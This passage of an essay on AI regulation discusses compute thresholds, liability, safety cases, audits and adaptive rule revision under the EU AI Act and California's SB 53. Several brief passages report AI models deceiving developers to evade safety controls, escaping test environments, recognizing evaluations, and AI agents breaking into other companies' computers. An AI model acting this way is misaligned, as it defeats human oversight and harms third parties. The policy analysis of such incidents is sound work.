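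Ashby's law also suggests a weakness in the example rule. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the law to AI agents and concludes, without claiming a proof, that a single audit is a poor match for systems that keep finding new ways to act. A test before release has the same limitation if nobody monitors the agents afterwards.

### What a compute threshold measures

Compute thresholds are the best-known simple rule in AI law. Training computation is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) × the number of tokens (the pieces of text it is trained on). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in California's SB 53. SB 53 also has a simple revenue test, which limits its heaviest duties to developers with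 annual revenue above $500 million.

Governments use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its capabilities and risks, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains. A developer can calculate this amount before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that a computation threshold still applies when tests miss a danger nobody has thought of. The government only needs to know that more computation tends to produce more capable models.

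Better training methods weaken this link. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. A developer can also save computation by starting from an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. Distillation can produce a comparable model with much less computation.

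As developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold covers more models, many of them ordinary by the standards of the day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes raising the threshold over time so that it covers only a few. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models can fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

One proposed solution is to count "effective compute", which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a way to account for efficiency. If training has become eight times as efficient, 2 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.6 × 10^26. Officials would then have to estimate the efficiency gain, and developers could dispute the estimate, so the rule would be much less simple.

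### Computation after training

The extra computation that reasoning models do while answering also makes thresholds less reliable. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that multiplying this computation by 10 improves performance as much as multiplying training computation by 10^0.7, or about 5. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds, would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26, which is well above them, if it used 10,000 times as much computation per answer.

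If an ordinary answer cost one cent, one of these answers would cost about $100. That is too much for most uses, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers could afford it. Ord also notes that many methods stop helping beyond a certain point, and that extra computation helps most with tasks where someone can check the solution, such as mathematics and programming.

The laws cover some computation after the main training run. The AI Act counts what a developer uses to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Neither counts computation that users pay for afterwards. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include it. Ord sees a difficulty in counting it, because a threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well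 as on the model itself.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to govern models in use, such as monitoring requests or verifying which model a company is running. Fifteen rely on technology already used commercially. None was rated adequate against a company backed by a capable state. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the methods and gave exactly the same rating to five.

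Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for selecting models to examine but not as a complete system of regulation. The AI Act already treats its threshold this way to some extent. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Thresholds are probably best at catching a dangerous ability when it first appears, because the developers who spend most on training will often be the first to produce it. Thresholds are much worse at catching the cheaper models that acquire the same ability two years later, but by then officials could have test results from the first models and know what to look for.

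### Who has to know what

A threshold only determines which models a rule covers, so a government still has to decide what to require of their developers. Several tools let it leave much of the causal reasoning to someone else.

| Tool | What the government must know | What it need not know | How the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | That computation roughly tracks capability | Which abilities a model will have | Dangerous models fall below the threshold |
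| Disclosure and incident reports | Which facts and events matter | What causes the harm | Developers miss or hide events, or nobody acts on the reports |
| Strict liability | Who caused a harm and what it cost, once it has happened | How to make a model safe | Victims can't prove the cause, or the developer can't pay |
| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require | What the cover should cost | Insurers can't estimate the risk, or won't cover it |
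| Burden-shifting | What counts as a good argument for safety | Whether a particular model is dangerous | Officials accept weak arguments or block safe models |
| Independent audits | What standard auditors should apply | The details of each developer's work | Auditors try to please the developers who pay them |
| Regulatory markets | What outcome it wants and how to check it | The best way to achieve it | Too few customers, or weak supervision of the private regulators |

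Disclosure and incident reports require the least causal knowledge, but the results can be hard to interpret. Suppose developers report 20 incidents one year and 40 the next. Safety may still have improved, because they may have reported a fifth of 100 incidents in the first year and half of 80 in the second.

People report more of their mistakes if doing so doesn't get them into trouble. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI law could similarly separate the office that collects reports from the one that imposes fines.

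### Liability and insurance

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts then don't have to decide how much testing is enough, and a developer who knows a cheap way to prevent harm has a reason to use it.

Victims still have to prove causation. Judge and Elahi, in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, argue that complexity undermines the principle that the polluter pays, because cause and effect are no longer predictable. This is a serious problem for AI, although investigators traced much of the Hugging Face attack. Courts can also sometimes decide cases without a complete trace. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women developed cancer or precancerous growths after their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. Many companies made the same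 drug, and the women could not show which company had made the DES their mothers took. California's highest court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. This approach would be harder to apply to AI, because models differ in how dangerous they are.

The EU has also made causation easier to prove. Its new product liability law covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect likely caused the harm, a court can presume that it did. The company can then try to disprove this. Only individuals can claim, so the law might help a patient but not a hospital.

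Liability also works badly when the harm is larger than the developer's assets. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, and a safeguard that costs $80 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society 0.5 per cent of $20 billion, or $100 million a year, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so it would save just $25 million a year by buying the safeguard and has no financial reason to do so.

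Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of a developer being unable to pay, but it would not help victims prove their case. If the developer had to buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer noticed the safeguard, the premium could fall by $100 million. But if victims could prove causation only half the time, the saving would be $50 million, again less than the cost of the safeguard.

Insurers would struggle to price an AI catastrophe, as they do with nuclear accidents, but they could probably learn to price more common harms such as AI-assisted fraud. Nineteenth-century insurers inspected the steam boilers they covered, and boilers exploded often enough for them to learn what made a boiler safe.

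### Making the developer argue for safety

A government can also shift the burden of proof to developers. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The evidence is inconclusive for 40 of them, including five of the dangerous ones. If the government must prove danger, all 40 are released. Requiring developers to prove safety instead would withhold the five dangerous models, along with 35 safe ones. Shifting the burden is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than seven times as much harm, on average, as withholding a safe one.

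The United States already regulates medicines this way. Companies have had to show since 1938 that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works. For machinery, companies usually show safety through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

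Under this approach, the example rule would require a developer to explain why its test results justify a release. If the tests found that a model could help make a pathogen, the developer would have to describe its safeguards and show that they work. This would strengthen the weakest link in the rule's causal chain, but only if officials could reject a bad argument.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. AI developers have a similar reason to look mainly for evidence in their favour. So although a regulator doesn't have to write the safety case itself, it needs experts who can look for what the case leaves out.

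### Auditors and regulatory markets

An independent auditor can supply some of that expertise, but developers usually choose and pay their auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired auditors to measure their pollution. They randomly selected some factories to have auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and further checked for accuracy. These auditors reported pollution much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could try a similar method for its AI audits, although testing an AI model requires more judgement than measuring pollution.

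*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators that could achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one, but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. The regulators would compete to invent better methods, and any that failed to achieve the required outcomes could lose their licences.

They think this would solve two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and industry bodies that have the skill are not accountable to voters. The second point is most persuasive for questions such as what counts as fair hiring, where people disagree about values. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.)

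For driverless cars, a government could set a maximum accident rate and check whether each private regulator's customers stayed below it. Hadfield and Clark also apply the idea to the risk that frontier models will help someone make a biological weapon. A government-appointed expert group would license testing companies whose methods gave "high confidence" that a model would not provide such help. But the experts could not count prevented attacks, so they would have to judge the methods directly. The government would then need much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply.

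Hadfield and Clark accept that the market could fail in other ways. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, there may not be enough work to support competing private regulators. A private regulator could also win customers by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave misleading ratings with no formal government oversight. American aviation officials supervised Boeing too weakly before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield and Clark conclude that governments would still have to pay for their own experts and be willing to withdraw licences.

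This kind of market is therefore more promising for harms that governments can count, such as fraud, than for rare disasters. A government may do better to build its own institute for pathogen tests, since it would need most of the same experts to supervise private ones.

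## Rules designed to be revised

Compute thresholds become outdated as training gets more efficient, and auditors' tests become outdated as models gain new abilities. Under adaptive regulation, the government plans in advance how it will monitor a rule's effects and how it will revise the rule if they are disappointing. This makes a rule easier to justify when causes are uncertain, because the government can act without being sure that its first causal account is right, as long as it can show that it would notice and correct a mistake.

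### A loop with four parts

Officials observe what happens under the rule, something triggers a review, someone with the authority changes the rule, and officials record what they learned for the next review. Under the example rule, they might notice that models have begun to recognize the required tests, open a review, replace the tests, and publish how well the new ones work.

One slow step in revising a rule can cancel out the speed of the others. Suppose officials measure how much computation it takes to train a model with some dangerous ability, then set the threshold at that amount. If better methods halve the amount every eight months, the threshold will be too high by the time it takes effect.

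| Loop | Months to observe | Months until a review starts | Months to change the rule | How many times too high the threshold is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every part slow | 12 | 12 | 24 | 64 |
| Fast observation only | 1 | 12 | 24 | 25 |
| **Fast, but the review waits for a fixed date** | **1** | **48** | **6** | **117** |
| Every part fast | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

In the third row, officials observe and legislate quickly, but the review has to wait four years, and the threshold ends up further out than if every step had been slow. Officials could choose a lower threshold to allow for the delay, but they would be relying on a forecast.

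Delay can also make officials overreact, like someone who keeps turning up the heat in a slow shower until the water scalds them. If a rule takes a year to affect the number of incidents and officials tighten it every six months, they will tighten it again before they see what the first change did.

### Eight European laws

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) examines how well EU law provides for such a loop. Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar, checked eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria.

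| Part of the loop | Schrepel's criteria | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Must officials collect data? In real time? In a form that computers can process? | About 75 per cent of the laws require data collection, two have machine-readable reporting, and one requires real-time monitoring |
| Trigger | Does the law define indicators? Does it set review dates? Is the review compulsory? | Two laws define indicators, and six use escape phrases such as "where appropriate" |
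| Change | By what procedure? Which parts can the Commission change itself? How much can change? In which direction? | The Commission can change many technical details, but core definitions need new legislation |
| Learn | Does some body have the job of proposing changes? Who can start a revision? Must officials consult outsiders? Must they assess the impact? | The AI Act has the most developed institutions, but under all eight laws only the Commission can start a revision |

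Schrepel concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes". Its laws require officials to collect information but rarely specify which findings would oblige them to act.

His study is based on legal texts, so it doesn't cover how officials apply the rules in practice. It also doesn't test whether laws that meet more of the criteria work better. The Commission's monopoly comes mostly from the EU treaties, which give it a near-exclusive right to propose legislation of any kind.

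Schrepel would let other bodies start a review. For example, member states with at least 35 per cent of the EU's population could demand one. A set number of harmful incidents could also start one automatically. Officials would then have to propose a change or explain why they had kept the rule unchanged.

### How the AI Act changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. ChatGPT, which appeared the next year, runs on a model that could help diagnose a patient, write a poem or write computer code, so the model did not fit any one category. Negotiators therefore added the separate duties for general-purpose models.

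Schrepel uses this episode to answer people who think broad principles can keep a law up to date. Broad wording helps when a new product fits the law's basic categories, but ChatGPT did not fit the Act's. He thinks the EU managed the redesign only because the Act was still a proposal. If it had already been law, the change would have required a new proposal from the Commission and a second round of negotiations.

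The final Act provides for some later changes. Under Article 112, the Commission must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and wider matters such as enforcement every four years. The Commission can change the compute threshold on its own, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Changing the definition of an AI system would need new legislation. The Act requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", and leaves that judgment to the Commission.

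The EU has since amended the Act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and its changes took effect on 27 July 2026. Redesigning the Act was certainly easier before adoption, but the speed of these amendments makes it unlikely that a redesign would have been impossible afterwards.

The Omnibus mainly delayed existing duties. Those for high-risk uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, so companies did not know exactly how to comply.

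The EU delayed the duties after learning that it had overestimated how fast people could write standards. It learned nothing about whether the duties prevent harm, because they had never applied, and the delay postponed that evidence by at least a year. The Commission had first suggested that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between another delay and a law that companies can't follow.

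The Omnibus also banned systems that make non-consensual intimate images. Legislators added the ban in response to an observed harm, within months of the chatbot Grok producing such images on a large scale.

### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. An early version would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer", according to a California Assembly analysis from July 2025. The final law dropped this power, as FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends changes, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

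*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, criticizes the law because it "lacks updateability". This would be a bigger problem for a federal law than it is in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year.

The first year exposed a gap in what developers must report to the state. The reportable incidents listed in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. An AI agent's break-in to another company's computers may not fall into any of these categories. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), advocates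 of stricter rules want a lower threshold that covers more incidents like the hackings of summer 2026.

Singer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment. They still think SB 53 was a critical first step, but they want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, get better at evaluating models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

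Outsiders can't yet judge how much the law has revealed. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, and the first official summary is not due until January 2027. Most of what the public knows about the summer's attacks came from the companies involved and from METR's investigation.

California is revising SB 53 anyway, in response to the news rather than under any clause in the law. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes within two months. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justifies the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. The recommendations include a power to shut down dangerous models and compulsory independent testing, both similar to measures in the bill that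 Newsom vetoed in 2024. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Newsom also moved some deadlines forward by about a year in two new laws on AI auditors (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The EU had moved its deadlines back that same summer.

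AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California's experience partly supports this, since legislators now have a working system they can strengthen. It also shows that a law with weak review clauses can change quickly when the public is alarmed. Harms that build up slowly, such as job losses, may never cause that kind of alarm, so a law that covers them needs a better trigger for revision than news coverage.

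### Triggers set in advance

The best-known triggers in the AI industry are *if-then commitments*, which the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 essay. A developer promises that if a model gains a certain ability, the developer will have certain protections in place or delay the model. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. In May 2024, 16 companies accepted such commitments at a summit in Seoul.

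At least one such trigger has worked. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and safeguards. The company had not established that the model was dangerous, but its policy required these measures because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's most demanding promise was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a developer that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that don't. But if every developer adopted the same condition, nobody would pause in a close race, when developers are most tempted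 to cut corners.

A trigger is more binding when the party that has to act on it cannot cancel it. A law can set such a trigger and apply the same condition to every developer, but somebody still has to measure whether developers have met it. In its carbon market, the EU has since 2019 automatically held back some emission permits from auction when more than 833 million are in circulation, and it releases some when the number falls below 400 million. The EU keeps the register of permits, so the number is easy to measure and there is little to dispute. By contrast, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed so widely that a trigger based on them would probably lead to disputes about the measurement.

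Officials may also follow a trigger that comes too late. In the 1980s American regulators let many failing savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regulators to restrict a bank once its capital fell below set levels, and normally to close it within 90 days of its reaching the lowest level. Regulators generally followed these rules in the financial crisis that began in 2007. But banks' reported capital often fell only after they were in serious trouble, and their failures still cost the deposit insurance fund tens of billions of dollars.

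For the example rule, researchers could plant hidden abilities in models and measure what share of them the required tests detect. If the share fell below, say, 80 per cent, the agency would have to replace the tests within 90 days. Researchers could repeat the measurement every few months, so that the agency could replace weak tests before a missed ability hurt anyone. The developers should not know which abilities the researchers had planted, or they could train their testers to find only those.

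### Revision by discretion

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 without a trigger of this kind, and officials lifted the restriction after informal talks. Such discretion is useful because no legislator can list every danger beforehand, and it lets officials change course quickly. But when officials don't publish their conditions for imposing and lifting a restriction, other developers can't tell what to avoid, people outside the talks can't judge whether the restriction prevented harm, and later officials learn very little from it.

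California's proposed power to shut down AI models would give officials discretion within written conditions. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

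This would give courts something to check and make the state learn from each use of the power. "Compelling evidence" is still vague, and nobody will know how demanding it is until officials and judges have applied it to a real case. The standard may also be too demanding for harms that spread quickly, for which Kolt and colleagues want officials to act on interim test results.

### Older fields

Planned revision is older than AI law. In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen published a survey of American environmental, health and safety regulation, looking for programmes that both produced new knowledge and revised their rules in response. They found several, but concluded that such programmes were rare.

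Air pollution is the best-known American case. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its main limits every five years, with advice from independent scientists. In 1997 the agency set its first limits on fine particles, partly because two large studies had linked the particles to early death. Industry groups disputed the studies, and Congress paid for more research. An institute funded by the EPA and carmakers reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results in 2000. The EPA lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

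The EPA reviewed its particle limits less often than the law required. It completed reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, an average of more than eight years apart. It finished the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association sued and a judge set a deadline. A review date therefore binds officials much more firmly if outsiders can sue to enforce it.

US aviation separates accident investigation from rulemaking. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. Congress made the board fully independent of the department in the 1970s because an investigator may have to conclude that the department's own rules contributed to a crash.

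Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who study how regulators learn, distinguish revisions that officials decide on from automatic ones, such as those in the carbon market. Automatic revision is faster and harder to block, but it can respond only to what its designers foresaw. Bennear and Wiener also want agencies to plan data collection when they write a rule, because a later review may otherwise lack the data it needs.

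These fields have an advantage over AI. An air monitor measures the same particles every year, but the models an AI regulator studies may be several generations old by the time the study ends.

### Objections to constant revision

Companies need to know what the law requires, and frequent changes make that harder. Schrepel replies that EU courts require rules that let people know their obligations, but don't require that the rules never change. If a law states when reviews will happen and what can trigger a change, companies can prepare. That is a good answer for scheduled reviews, but a developer who knows that a threshold may change still doesn't know what it will be when a long project ends.

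The best interval between revisions depends on what each one costs. Let *F* be the cost to companies of adjusting to a revision, and suppose that the harm from an ageing rule grows by *k* a month. If *T* is the number of months between revisions, the average monthly cost is

*k* × *T* ÷ 2 + *F* ÷ *T*

which is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*F* ÷ *k*. If *F* is $18 million and *k* is $1 million, the best interval is six months and the average cost is $6 million a month. Revising the rule every four years would cost about $24 million a month. If each revision cost companies four times as much, the best interval would only double, to a year.

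Revision also gives companies repeated chances to shape a rule. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed California's earlier bill, asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to monitor for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. This wording would cover many break-ins, but perhaps not an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without touching any confidential data. If legislators copied it, OpenAI would have decided which of its own accidents the law covers.

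Expertise is also scarce, so people move between the organizations involved, and a regulator will often depend on advice from people who have worked for developers or may do so later. For example, two contributors to the Carnegie study have since taken new jobs, one at Anthropic and the other at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not evidence that either contributor was biased.

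Schrepel thinks capture would be harder if several bodies could start a review, because a company could not block all of them. But a company that wanted a weaker rule would need to persuade only one. Auditors may also be influenced by the companies they audit. A METR employee told California state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, CalMatters reports. The state's expert panel would address that pressure by having officials assign work to auditors.

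Critics also worry that revisions will only make rules stricter, because the press reports accidents but not unnecessary safeguards. California's main proposals would all tighten the law. Schrepel answers that relaxing a fixed rule takes a new statute, whereas an adaptive rule can be loosened as well as tightened. Governments have moved to loosen some adaptive rules. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, and in November 2025 the EPA asked a court to strike down its own 2024 limit on fine particles.

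A testing rule could loosen over time by dropping any test that has found no danger in 50 models. The agency should interpret such a record cautiously, since 50 clean results are compatible with a danger in up to 6 per cent of models.

When an agency changes a threshold, no elected politician has to vote for it. EU law limits this loss of accountability by reserving the essential parts of a law for legislators and letting Parliament or the Council block many other changes. Congress can't easily copy that arrangement, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision of this kind only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. Voters could at least find out who was responsible if, as Schrepel also proposes, officials published a record of each change, including the condition that triggered it, the advice they received and their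 reasons.

The hardest objection is that officials may revise a rule without knowing whether it caused the change they observed. Suppose incidents average 20 a year and the underlying risk stays the same. About 5% of years will have 28 or more incidents by chance. If such a year triggers a revision, the next year will have about 20 incidents on average, so a revision that had no effect will seem to have cut incidents by more than a quarter. Similarly, Britain put speed cameras on roads that had just had many crashes, and part of the later fall in crashes would have happened without the cameras.

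Schrepel suggests comparing countries with stricter and looser rules, asking entrepreneurs which projects they abandoned, and temporarily exempting some companies from a rule. These methods might help measure the burden a rule imposes, though companies that apply for an exemption will differ from those that don't. He says less about measuring the harm a rule prevents.

A government can avoid part of this problem by revising one link of the causal chain at a time. Suppose an agency replaces a test that finds only 60 per cent of planted abilities with one that finds 85 per cent. Researchers can run both tests on the same models. If the old test still finds 60 per cent, the new test caused the improvement, regardless of how many incidents happen that year.
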